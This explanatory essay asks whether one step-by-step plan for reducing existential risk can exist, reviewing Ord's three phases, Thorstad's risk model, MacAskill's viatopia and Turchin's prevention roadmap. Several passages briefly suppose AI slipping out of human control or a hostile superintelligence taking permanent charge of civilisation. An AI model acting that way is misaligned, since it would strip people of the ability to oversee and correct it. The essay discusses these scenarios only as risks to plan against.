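# Can there be one step-by-step plan for reducing existential risk?

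## The question and what a full plan would have to contain

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Researchers most often study nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. For more than two decades, philosophers, government analysts and volunteers have listed such risks and proposed ways to reduce them, from arms treaties and asteroid surveys to food stockpiles and pauses in AI development. It is much less clear that anyone has turned these proposals into a plan, meaning one ordered set of steps, with goals and subgoals, that leads from the present to lasting safety.

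A contributor to an online forum looked for a single practical plan for human survival that people could keep as a shared to-do list, and found two documents that came close. A roadmap by Alexey Turchin, a researcher on extinction risks, maps many useful measures onto stages of technological and social development but does not break them down into steps. A paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, covers assessing all the risks together but also has no step-by-step plan. The contributor then wrote a rough draft of a plan. Readers pointed out that it dealt only with AI, and one thought that specialists in each risk would do the job better.

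Turchin would probably not dispute the verdict on the roadmap. In *Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks* he concedes that "we do not have a good plan", because each candidate has its own dangers and nobody knows how to implement it, though he thinks some plan is better than none. Turchin's *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* attributes the problem to a lack of structure, which makes it hard to choose among the existing ideas or carry them out in the right order.

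The Australian science writer Julian Cribb also aimed at the whole field in his 2023 book *How to Fix a Broken Planet*. In *A plan for human survival*, published in Pearls and Irritations, he calls the book a first draft of a world plan of action. He says it lists the main things that governments, institutions and individuals can do, and that no short book could give the complete answer.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

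The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the definition most people now use: a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely, or will permanently lose most of what it could have become. The second half of the definition covers several kinds of loss. Humanity might survive but stagnate forever, because civilisation collapsed and never recovered, or because a stable world regime blocked all further technological change. It might reach the highest level of technology it is capable of, but in a dismal form that nobody could put right. Or it might reach that level in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards.

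A large asteroid is the simplest example of an existential risk. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that an object about three kilometres across strikes the Earth roughly once in ten million years, and that such an impact could drive humans and many other species extinct.

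A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. The usual example is the Black Death. According to the reference entry *Global catastrophic risk*, about a tenth of the people then alive died in it, but it did no clear damage to humanity's prospects in the long run. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, adopts a range from earlier work of 10% to 25% of the world's population lost, which puts the Black Death at the bottom. The review treats existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, the extreme cases from which humanity could not recover.

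The distinction matters to a planner because the two categories can call for different work. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was very much larger, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years and only the second war would rule out all of that future history. A planner who counted deaths would treat the two wars as nearly the same problem, but for someone planning against existential risk, whether the surviving 1% could rebuild is one of the most important questions, and it calls for different work from preventing war.

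None of these definitions is settled, as Sundaram and Mani point out, and the choice changes what a plan has to cover. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction. This excludes a permanent world tyranny, which Bostrom's definition could include. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* also raises the awkward questions of how much of humanity's potential has to be lost before the loss counts, and whether the catastrophe has to be a specific event or could be something that never looks catastrophic at the time.

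The main risks also pose very different planning problems. Geologists estimate from past eruptions that a supereruption happens about every 15,000 years. For nuclear war in this century, Willis and colleagues report estimates from negligible to more than 80%. They cite a probability below 1% for warming of more than 4°C. They find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for judging how likely a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack is. They give no figure for AI, calling the likelihood deeply uncertain. Bostrom argues that most of the danger comes from human-made risks, because humanity has survived the natural ones for hundreds of thousands of years and has no such record with new technologies. He reported that people who had examined the matter typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%, but warned that such numbers rely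 heavily on subjective judgement.

### Six requirements

A plan for reducing existential risk can usefully be compared to a plan for building a house, since most people have some idea of what goes wrong when a house plan is incomplete. From here on, "unified plan" means a plan that meets six requirements.

1. Full scope. It covers all the main existential risks, because a civilisation that has dealt with every risk but one can still be destroyed by that one. A design for a house that leaves out the drains is not a nearly finished design.
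2. A defined end state. It describes the condition the steps are meant to bring about; otherwise nobody can tell whether they lead there. The builder works from a drawing of the finished house.
3. Subgoals with a test of completion. "Improve international cooperation" can go on for ever, so each intermediate goal needs a check that it can pass or fail. An inspector approves the wiring before the plasterer covers it up.
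4. A reasoned order. The plan gives the sequence and the grounds for it, because some steps make others possible and some do harm if they come too early. The foundation must precede the walls. The garden and the bedroom paint can come in either order, and a good plan admits as much instead of inventing a sequence.
5. An owner for each step. Some particular body has the job and the power to do it, since nobody in particular will start on a task that belongs to "humanity". The electrician has a contract for the wiring.
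6. Branches for failure. The plan sets out in advance what to do if a step fails or circumstances change, because after an existential catastrophe there is no second attempt. If the ground turns out to be waterlogged, the builder drives piles.

These six requirements are meant for comparing documents, and no official body has adopted them. The closest official equivalent is a set of six characteristics that GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, drew up in 2004 to judge national strategies. The two sets overlap considerably. GAO looked for a stated scope, goals with subordinate objectives and performance measures, and clear organisational roles. It also looked for an account of resources and investments, which any real plan would need but the six requirements above omit. GAO's headings do not cover the order of steps or what to do when one fails.

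GAO's results are a reason not to apply any such standard too strictly, since a plan can miss several requirements and still be worth having. GAO examined seven US strategies on terrorism and homeland security. Most addressed all six characteristics at least in part, but none covered every element. Those strategies came from a single government and dealt with related threats. A plan for every existential risk would need many governments to cooperate on problems that have little in common, so it would be surprising if a first attempt did better.

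Even full scope is difficult, because lists of the risks differ. Willis and colleagues cover the six hazards named at the beginning of this section. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids, but none on natural pandemics or supervolcanoes, and it treats AI mainly as a military problem. Sundaram and Mani complain that the US Congress's criteria for choosing its own examples of threats remain unclear. A unified plan therefore needs a rule for what belongs in it, and probably some way of adding risks that nobody has thought of yet.

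### Plans and the documents that resemble them

People use "plan" for several different kinds of document, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 treats some of them separately. Its provisions now in the U.S. Code require the Secretary of Homeland Security to give Congress a report with a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones, and expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of catastrophe over the next 30 years. The Secretary must also write a separate strategy for supplying American civilians with food, water, shelter and other basic needs after a catastrophe, and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must test it in an exercise.

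The strategy comes closer to a plan than anything else in the Act. It has an owner and a test, and its writers must assume that critical infrastructure is down, state and local governments are largely inoperable, and the armed forces are too busy to help. But it covers only one country, and it starts after the catastrophe has happened, so it doesn't include prevention.

A list of risks usually meets the requirement of scope but none of the others. A current example is the Global Challenges Foundation's report, which gives an overview of each risk's causes and existing governance, followed by an article in which a specialist discusses possible ways forward. According to the foreword, the risks are deeply interconnected and nobody can deal with them in isolation. But the chapters cover them one at a time, and the report doesn't address whether work on asteroids, for instance, should wait for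 work on nuclear weapons.

An assessment also estimates how likely and how bad each risk is. It usually has broad scope and gives some reasons for doing things in a particular order, but it doesn't settle that order or assign the work. Willis and colleagues list measures for their six hazards in a grid, grouped by whether they make the event less likely, interrupt the mechanism behind it, soften its effects, or help with response and recovery. Some cells are nearly empty. The researchers know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, and they mark response and recovery for AI as "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

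The fuller cells show why a grid of measures falls short of a plan. Under AI, the grid lists both developing safe and trustworthy systems and pausing development until safety protocols exist, but it doesn't specify whether these are alternatives or successive steps. The nuclear column includes both reducing international tensions and counterforce, which means striking the enemy's weapons to limit the damage they can do. Preparing for counterforce could easily raise those tensions again. An assessment only has to set out the available measures, but somebody would have to resolve these questions before acting.

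Willis and colleagues also recommend developing plans and strategies for these risks when adequate evidence supports the assessments. That is sensible advice for a government department, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan meant to cover every existential risk. Their evidence is good for asteroids and thin for AI and engineered pandemics, so a planner who followed only this recommendation would have detailed plans for some of the least likely disasters and none for the risks Bostrom thinks matter most. Willis and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they separately recommend adapting planning to uncertainties that no research will resolve.

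Roadmaps and sets of options focus more on actions than on hazards. A roadmap arranges possible actions by type or period, so it tends to have a wide scope and a rough chronology, but it seldom specifies who is responsible for each action or how to tell when it is complete. A set of options lists subgoals and leaves the reader to choose and order them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, began such a set for nuclear risk. It sorted intermediate goals by whether they would make nuclear conflict less likely, make it less harmful if it happened, or improve resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from a catastrophe.

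Leaving out the order can be deliberate. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, prefers the word "playbook" to "plan" in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. To him, a plan implies that doing nothing means near-certain failure and that success depends on achieving several goals that would not otherwise be met, as in starting a company. He thinks AI risk is different because he sees a real chance of avoiding disaster even if the field working on it grows little further. If he is right, a document that lacks the required order may describe a situation in which order matters less.

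A scenario describes a sequence of events without assigning anyone a task, though having a sequence makes it easy to mistake for a plan. Sundaram and Mani mention a typical one, in which nuclear conflict causes firestorms, the firestorms put soot into the stratosphere, and the soot leads to famine. A scenario usually meets none of the six requirements by itself, but it is useful for working out a plan's branches, since someone could intervene at each link in the chain.

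Plans with properly ordered steps exist, but each generally covers one risk, so they can meet most of the requirements except full scope. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal for dealing with the risk of extinction from AI, divides its measures for policymakers into three phases, beginning with a "Phase 0" of institutions, laws and policies that countries should put in place immediately. It has a sequence and is clear about who should act, but a government that carried out all three phases would still need separate plans for pandemics and nuclear war.

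## The end state a plan would aim at

People planning for a single risk know roughly what success looks like, such as nobody building the dangerous AI or astronomers having found every large asteroid. The end state is much harder to describe for a plan that covers every existential risk, but the planner needs that description to work backwards to the steps that must come first.

The choice of end state also changes a plan's first steps. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sort the possible futures into four kinds, in which civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, goes through a radical technological change, or spreads into space. They show that one ethical view, which values all welfare equally whenever it occurs, could support quite different priorities. If only extinction can change the long-run course, preventing extinction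 comes first. If a technological breakthrough could arrive before any catastrophe, it might be right to speed it up. If nothing anyone does today affects the long run, people should concentrate on helping those alive now. Two planners with the same values could therefore disagree about whether to speed up a technology or delay it. Baum and colleagues also think civilisation is unlikely to stay as it is into the distant future, so a planner can't simply choose the present as the end state.

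### Ord's three phases

The best-known proposal is the three-phase strategy for humanity in the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then enters the Long Reflection, a period for working out what kind of future would be best. It sets about achieving its potential only after that. Turchin's roadmap also ends in a state of safety, which he calls "indestructibility".

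*What is existential security*, a commentary that quotes Ord at length, explains that the first phase has two strands. Humanity has to preserve its potential by getting out of immediate danger, and protect it by building lasting safeguards. Ord compares this to fighting the latest fire while making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks people can work on both at once.

"Stays low" is the demanding part of the definition. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would survive for another 100 centuries on average, which is only 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk is instead 1% this century, 0.9% the next, 0.81% the one after, and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is better than 90%, because these risks add up to only 10%, while a constant 1% adds up without limit. Commenters in a question session with Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum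 gave the general rule that humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number.

If the future has an end, a tiny constant risk would also be low enough. The commentary on Ord shows that a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. Current estimates are all far higher. State risks, which accumulate for as long as a condition lasts, are therefore a problem for any end state that only keeps them at their current level.

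Ord explained the order of the phases to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He said that if humanity could act as one agent, it would put out the fires, install alarms and sprinklers, decide how to use its resources well, and then use them. Later generations can work out what an ideal world would look like, but they will exist only if people get through the present danger.

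Security also gives people time for choices that may be hard to undo. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord's examples include how to govern a growing number of planets and whether to let people alter their bodies and ways of living in different directions. He thinks the Long Reflection could last for centuries. Others have suggested far longer. The reference entry *Long reflection* quotes William MacAskill, a philosopher who has promoted the idea with Ord, as saying "perhaps a million years".

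A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that some ethical questions need answers now, because the answers affect which risks to reduce. Some philosophers believe that creating people with miserable lives is bad, but that creating people with good lives isn't in itself good. A planner who agreed might prefer a peaceful extinction to a permanent dystopia, and would put far more effort into preventing the dystopia. Ord answers that humanity should survive to keep its options open, since it can always reconsider. The reviewer replies that survival can close off options too, if the world becomes stuck in a terrible state. This objection leaves Ord's sequence intact but moves some of the ethical reflection into the first phase, where Ord allows for it but doesn't consider it urgent.

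AI is a harder problem for the sequence. In the forum session, one reader asked how a Long Reflection could fit with a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) that shared human values. Such a system could speed up whatever thinking remained, so the reflection would be short, and people would need to have done most of it before building the system. The reader saw no explanation in *The Precipice*. Another reader worried that the measures for reaching security might themselves determine the future, for instance if worldwide policing against catastrophe became permanent totalitarianism. Ord recorded his answers to the session on video.

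The seriousness of the objection probably depends on what the builders have to decide in advance. If a superintelligence needs a final set of values from the start, Ord's sequence doesn't work, because humanity would have to finish the second phase during the first. If the builders can make a system that leaves people free to change their minds, the sequence still works and only the timetable changes, so that a reflection that would have taken centuries might take weeks.

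Delaying superintelligence would also preserve the order. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China. This is a change of emphasis from 2020, when he said on a Future of Life Institute podcast about his book *The Precipice* that he didn't recommend trying to slow technological progress, because if one country held back, others might run ahead. A moratorium covers much less than technology as a whole, but it needs the kind of cooperation he doubted then.

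### Why surviving this century is not enough

The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much depends on the word "stays". His paper *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

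If existential risk stays at 20% per century, the expected value of the whole future equals that of only four centuries, compared with almost a thousand if the risk stays at 0.1%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave all later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f times r. Surviving it secures this century's value plus the expected value of all the later ones, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

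fr × v/r = fv.

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on the level of risk, r. When r is higher, there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2%, and even removing this century's risk completely gains no more than one century's value.

For example, suppose people remove a 20% risk this century. If every later century also carries a 20% risk, surviving this one is worth 1/0.2, or five centuries. Removing the risk raises the chance of getting those five centuries by 20 percentage points, so people gain one century. If the risk instead falls to 0.01% per century from then on, surviving this one is worth 1/0.0001, or 10,000 centuries, and the same action gains 2,000.

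The drop in risk also has to come soon. Thorstad's full formula allows for a dangerous period of any length, followed by permanently lower risk. The table shows the formula's results for the same action, removing this century's 20% risk, with the gain measured in centuries of value.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
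| 1% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 28 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 269 | 1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, it hardly matters how safe the world becomes afterwards, because humanity will almost certainly not survive that long. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on getting through the danger if it lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they would do better to enjoy the time left.

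Relaxing the model's assumptions helps less than one might expect. If people could cut the risk in every century by 90%, from 20% to 2%, they would gain 45 centuries, because even at 2% per century a catastrophe is likely before long. Assuming that each century is worth more than the last raises all the figures, but it raises them most where risk is already low.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He accepts that some of the work may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today, and the model gives no reason to oppose preventing a nuclear war. But a unified plan aims at the long-term future, and a plan that removed all of this century's risks and then stopped would gain only about a century. To secure the long-term future, the plan has to achieve lasting safety within a few centuries.

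### Whether lasting safety is a realistic goal

Thorstad uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" to name the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. He doubts it, since people think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and future technologies will presumably be even more powerful.

Ord, like Sagan, believes that the underlying problem is a shortage of wisdom, and that wisdom can catch up. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the moral case for reducing existential risk is strong but has barely been heard, and that environmentalism and animal welfare became part of ordinary morality very quickly. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, said these examples made her more worried, because climate change and factory farming had both got worse as more people came to care about them. Ord pointed to Britain's falling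 use of coal, but conceded that moral concern might not win.

Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how wisdom would reduce the risk enough. He uses unity as an example. If all countries merged into one actor, a government that now answers to 5% of the world's population would answer to twenty times as many people, so its reason to reduce existential risk would grow at most twentyfold. For China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's population, the factor would be below seven. He thinks the hypothesis requires a change many times larger. The comparison is rough, because a reason twenty times stronger could reduce the risk by much more or much less than a factor of twenty, but he is right that somebody has to explain how the reduction would happen.

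The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), he argues that even in a cautious, cooperative world, some groups could leave the sacrifices to others. Such a group could profit for a long time from a technology that had a one-in-a-thousand, or one-in-a-million, chance of destroying humanity each year. Suppressing the group might require something close to war, which would be dangerous in itself.

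Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model one of the best arguments for optimism. In the model, as a society grows richer, it gets less from each extra unit of consumption and has more to lose. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to spend more and more on safety, and existential risk rises for a time before falling towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most people who worry about existential risk blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources in the best way, but in practice each country would prefer to leave spending on safety to others. A plan might address this second weakness by making particular bodies responsible for that spending.

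Space settlement would protect humanity from natural disasters, since an asteroid is unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural existential risk over the next century at only about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks together. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence, or from an engineered disease that someone could carry there. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, because a catastrophe would take years to travel between them. Thorstad accepts this, but expects such settlements to take many millennia, which is too late to end a dangerous period that has to be short.

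Advanced AI could act sooner. Bostrom has suggested that it might bring civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage all the other risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too complicated for the paper, so his case against the time of perils omits what may be the most powerful mechanism proposed. Relying on it would also be dangerous. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at one in ten over the next century, his highest estimate for any single source, and a single entity in permanent control could itself be the kind of stable world regime that counts as an existential catastrophe.

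None of these arguments shows that lasting safety is likely, but it may not have to be likely for a plan to aim at it. Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer, suggested giving equal probability to worlds where risk rises, stays flat or falls. Nearly all the expected future lies in the world where it falls, so that is the world to plan for. By Thorstad's own figures, a 1% chance that risk drops to 0.01% after this century, instead of staying at 20%, raises the expected gain from removing this century's risk from one century to about 21.

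Schwitzgebel granted in the comments under his essay that a 1% chance of permanently low risk might be reasonable, given that people could spread out among the stars. His argument then depends more on the claim that nobody knows which actions today would help humanity survive for a million years. This is a better objection to a plan than the low odds, because a planner can aim at an unlikely outcome but needs some idea of which steps lead towards it.

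### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks that aiming at any final destination is a mistake. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he notes that past utopias tend to look appalling to later generations, and he expects the same of any designed now. He also rejects simply solving the most urgent problems one by one, because people would face many huge problems at once during the arrival of superintelligence and would need some way of choosing among them.

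MacAskill's alternative is "viatopia", a state of society that is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can see the sense in climbing to higher ground even if they don't know where they should end up. He describes the Long Reflection as one version of viatopia among others.

He gives a provisional list of its features. Almost any society would want some of these, whatever its aims, such as material abundance, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. Others would help a society choose its direction. People would reflect on their values and come to accept the better arguments over time, and a wide variety of futures would remain possible.

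Viatopia therefore requires more than safety. A society could be secure for a very long time and still make poor use of its opportunities because its people never seriously discussed what to do with them. The broader aim also creates conflicts. MacAskill wants to keep many futures open, but also wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Such institutions rule out some futures, and the list provides no way to decide which ones a society should be willing to lose.

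### From end state to subgoals

One advantage of existential security as a goal is that a planner can attach numbers to it. Ord describes a "risk budget" spread over humanity's whole future. Suppose the target for the next century is 1%. Ord estimates the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.1% each, and natural risks at about 0.01% in total. If those risks stayed the same, about 0.7% would remain for everything else. But he puts AI at 10% and engineered pandemics at about 3%, so their combined risk would have to fall nearly twentyfold.

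Ord reaches the AI figure by combining a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. A moratorium would lower the first probability, and safety research would lower the second. Working backwards from the end state therefore produces something like subgoals, with a rough idea of how much each has to achieve.

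Nobody can measure existential risk directly, so it would be hard to tell when a plan was complete. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that a more sceptical reading of the same thin evidence might put the risk for the century at one in 1,000 instead of one in six. Anyone who accepted that figure would conclude that the world had met the 1% target before the work began.

Viatopia is harder still to turn into steps because its features have no set thresholds. MacAskill has begun to identify possible actions in areas such as space governance and collective decision-making, but in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* he cautions that at this stage they are all only potential actions. He also told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

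Planners could instead choose subgoals that anyone can check, such as reserving seats in a legislature for people who represent future generations. Ord suggested to Fitch that the US Senate or the House of Lords might do this. But nobody can say how much these seats would lower existential risk, if at all.

A planner can still use existential security to judge proposed steps, even if the steps weren't derived from it. Talking two governments out of a war is worth doing for its own sake, but it brings lasting safety closer only if it also makes later wars less likely, for example by producing a treaty or a habit of consultation.

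## Turchin's map of ways to prevent human extinction

Alexey Turchin collected the existing proposals for preventing human extinction and arranged them on one chart that ends with a safe world, rather than working backwards from that world. He published drafts in 2015 and asked the public to improve them. In his post *Roadmap* on the forum LessWrong, he offered $50 for each new way of preventing extinction, from a $500 fund. An idea had to be rational, consistent with modern science and absent from the chart.

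One reader suggested using paperwork to obstruct dangerous research, and "piles of bureaucracy" now appears on the map under technology bans. Turchin rejected a proposal to buy up the world's nuclear material because people could still extract uranium from seawater. He soon spent twice the prize fund, and admitted that paying the prizes himself made him less generous than he wanted to be as the map's author.

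In all, he evaluated about 100 ideas and added 21 from the public. Collecting ideas this way makes a map broad, but it doesn't ensure that every entry reduces a risk. Another reader asked what mining other planets had to do with extinction. Turchin replied that he had included it for people who feared running out of resources, although he himself didn't believe in space mining without nanotechnology.

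The 2017 version of Turchin's map, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, fits dozens of boxes onto one chart. His 2018 paper explains the scheme and reduces it to a small table. He announced the paper and a newer version of the map on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks.

### Plans A to D, and the bad plans

Each row of the map is a plan. Turchin takes the idea of a Plan A and a Plan B from nuclear safety engineering, where a backup takes over if the main defence fails. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe. Plan B is to survive it, through general resilience, space settlements or refuges. Plan C, in case nobody survives, is to leave records, perhaps on the Moon, that a later civilisation might use to bring humans back. Plan D collects ideas with very little chance of success, such as asking aliens for help.

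Turchin's map has a separate group of "bad plans" that people have proposed but he thinks would make a catastrophe more likely. They include reducing the population, causing a small disaster to halt technological progress, and stopping research on extinction risks.

Prevention comes first because it acts closest to the cause, so there may still be a chance to try something else if it fails. For climate change, Turchin would make cutting emissions Plan A, removing carbon from the atmosphere Plan B, and dimming sunlight with aerosols Plan C. He concedes that a backup plan may be easier, since cutting emissions requires many countries to agree. But a government that turned to a backup plan early would give everyone a reason to stop cutting emissions.

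Plan A takes up much of the map. Turchin sees the main danger as dangerous technologies reaching dangerous people, including terrorists, dictators and AI programmers who overestimate their control. As technology gets cheaper, more people can obtain it, so most versions of Plan A are ways of watching and stopping the dangerous ones. A strengthened United Nations, networks of citizens and local bodies, or a benevolent superintelligence could do this. The map also includes a world government that comes to power through war, though Turchin stresses that he doesn't advocate it. Some narrower measures, such as quarantines, don't need worldwide control.

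He expects the worldwide versions to lead to nearly the same system, which uses AI and surveillance to detect dangers before they develop. The versions differ mainly in who runs it.

Turchin originally counted resilience and space settlement as parts of Plan A (prevention), and later moved them to Plan B (survival). This change has limited practical effect, because people would have to start work on them at the same time under either plan.

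### The stages, and the example of refuges

The map's columns are stages that Turchin applies to every plan. In Step 1, people study the risks and work out how to prevent them. In Step 2, they win support, raise money and build what they need, none of which can succeed without the research. Step 3 uses existing technology, for example in bans and video surveillance. Step 4 uses future technology, such as an AI that monitors the whole world for threats. This could end most of the risks but create new ones. Step 5 is indestructibility, when the chance of a global catastrophe is almost zero.

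Turchin starts with low-technology measures because they cost less, take less money from other projects, and can begin sooner, so they protect people for longer. They may become obsolete as new risks appear.

Turchin has studied refuges in more detail than most of the map, so they are a good test of whether the stages work. In the 2018 table, the row for refuges runs from bunkers to military submarines, then very large "ark" submarines, and finally refuges that use nanotechnology. The entries fit their columns badly. Bunkers appear under research, though people already know how to build them, and military submarines appear under preparation, though navies have operated them for decades. The row lists refuges from least to most advanced. The 2017 map includes more of the actual work, such as writing a textbook for rebuilding civilisation, storing seeds, and training and rotating crews.

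Turchin and Green's *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) goes much further and divides the use of submarines into eight stages. The table gives their preliminary estimates.

| Stage | Price | Time without outside supplies | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | None | 3–4 months | Now |
| Military submarines with an extra survival mission | $1–100 million | 4 months | 2020 |
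| One old submarine rebuilt as a refuge | About $1 billion | 6 months | 2025 |
| One new submarine designed as a refuge | $2 billion | 2 years or more | 2030 |
| One very large "ark" | $20 billion | 10–100 years | 2040 |
| A fleet of about ten special submarines | $100 billion | 2 years or more | 2040 |
| The same fleet, with a port island for each | $200 billion | 50 years | 2040–2050 |
| Future high-technology submarines | No estimate | Hundreds of years | After 2050 |

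The prices are very rough. Elsewhere in the article, Turchin and Green allow that an ark might cost as much as $100 billion.

To give nuclear submarines the extra survival mission, navies would put more women in the crews, so that the survivors could sustain a population, and add educational books, agricultural seeds and several tons of equipment. They would also instruct the crews to prepare for survival after a catastrophe. Turchin and Green think this would create 20 to 60 refuges at little extra cost if most of the world's nuclear submarines were given this mission and half of their crews were women. They also saw a chance to rebuild an old submarine cheaply, because they expected the US Navy to start retiring its Ohio-class missile submarines in 2029.

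However, Turchin and Green recommend the early stages and probably not the later ones. An ark or a fleet would take decades, might be obsolete before it was ready, and would use money that could go to biosafety or safe AI. A planner who followed the row for refuges to the end would therefore be going against Turchin's own advice. The map has no way of showing where to stop.

### The dates on the map

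The 2017 map puts low-technology defence between 2025 and 2050, and high-technology defence between 2050 and 2100. Turchin assumed that strong AI would arrive around 2050. During the prize competition, a reader had advised against giving any dates, because AI could arrive much sooner or much later and the rest of the map would shift with it. Turchin agreed the point was important. He had already replaced some of the dates with numbered steps, but he kept these two ranges.

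As of late 2026, Turchin's date for AI looks decades too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them more than any other evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that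 METR found most informative.

New dates might not last long either. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model forecasts had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026 below 4%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the general public, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records had all expected slower progress.

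Even without the dates, the columns would imply that all the rows advance together. Turchin allowed 25 years for bans, international agencies and surveillance before high-technology defences, including superintelligence, arrived. If AI research speeds up and diplomacy doesn't, one row could reach Step 4 while the others are still at Step 2. This gap is especially serious because Turchin thinks people would get only one attempt at a superintelligence that governs the world.

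The reader who objected to the dates suggested a better order, sorting measures by how many earlier steps they depend on. Some would be possible immediately, and others would have to wait for particular technologies or organisations. This order would hold even if AI progress sped up or slowed down, though people would still have to finish the earlier steps in time.

### How to choose among the plans

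The map contains far more than anyone could carry out, so Turchin's 2018 paper also discusses how to choose. The usefulness of a plan is the change it makes to the total probability of catastrophe for each dollar spent. To estimate this, a planner would need three probabilities:

- that the plan works if people carry it out;
- that it stops other plans from working, which Turchin calls its opportunity cost;
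- that it causes a global catastrophe itself.

Giving up advanced technology would mean losing large benefits, such as space settlement. A world government might cause a catastrophe by turning into a reckless dictatorship, and space stations could lead to space weapons. Turchin also lists things that affect whether decision-makers would adopt a plan, such as its price, the time it takes, the number of lives lost and the strength of the evidence for it.

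Turchin doesn't work through the calculation for any row of the map. He guesses instead that some version of Plan A has a 10% chance of success, Plan B 1%, and Plan C less than 0.01%. Each figure is the chance that the plan would prevent an otherwise certain global catastrophe if nobody carried out any other plan, so none of them is an estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

That condition makes the guesses difficult to use, because it leaves out the risk that a plan could cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20%, and a plan would prevent extinction in one in ten of the cases where it would otherwise occur. The plan would lower the chance to 18%. But if it also had a 3% chance of causing extinction itself, the total would be about 20.5%, which is worse than having no plan. Submarine refuges that saved humanity in only one case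 in a hundred would still lower the chance from 20% to 19.8%, provided they created no new danger. Turchin believes they create none, though he accepts that Plan B could be the better choice in some situations.

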